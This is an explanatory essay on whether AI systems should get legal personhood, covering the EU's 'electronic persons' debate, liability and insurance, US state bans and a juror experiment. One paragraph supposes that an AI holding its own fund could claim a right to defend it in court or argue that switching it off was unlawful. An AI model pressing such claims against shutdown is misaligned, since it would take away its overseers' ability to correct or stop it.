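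In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. In the same resolution, it also discussed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea of electronic persons in 2018, and the Commission did not take it up. In 2020 Parliament adopted a text stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

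The best argument for giving AI systems legal personhood is that a victim who cannot work out whether the developer, the vendor or the user was at fault could sue the system and collect from money set aside for such claims. Personhood could also suit an agent that keeps operating after its owner has gone out of business or can no longer be found. Supporters point out that the law already adapts personhood to different needs, since a company can own a building but cannot vote.

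Even if an AI system were a legal person, someone would have to fund the compensation it owed. Suppose the law requires each such system to hold €1 million, and one causes €5 million of damage. The victims lose €4 million unless they can also sue the people behind it. If they can, personhood adds little that compulsory insurance would not provide. Without that right to sue, a developer could limit its losses by putting its riskiest product into a separate legal person. Keith reports that the American panel discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the law for nuclear accidents, which would fund compensation without creating a new kind of person.

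Companies can also shield their owners through limited liability, so this danger is not unique to AI. But a company acts through people, and courts can punish those people when they commit crimes for it. An AI with legal personhood might have no such people to punish. Taking its money would deter it only if the risk of losing money affected its behaviour.

A further objection is that legal persons usually have rights as well as duties. If an AI system could own its compensation fund, someone might argue that it was entitled to defend the fund in court, or that switching it off was unlawful. Lawmakers could withhold such rights, as they withhold the vote from companies. This might be harder if evidence accumulated that some systems had interests of their own, but the reason for giving them legal protection would then be their welfare, not their usefulness as defendants.

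Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho denied it to AI, animals, natural features and inanimate objects in a 2022 law. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. None of these laws is based on tests of what AI systems can do, so they are not evidence about whether an AI system could be morally responsible.

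They also do not determine which person or company should pay instead. In the experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, some jurors moved part of the AI system's share of the fault to the victim. A judge could reduce that risk by telling jurors which duties the developer and the user had, and asking them to decide, before dividing the damages, whether each had met those duties.
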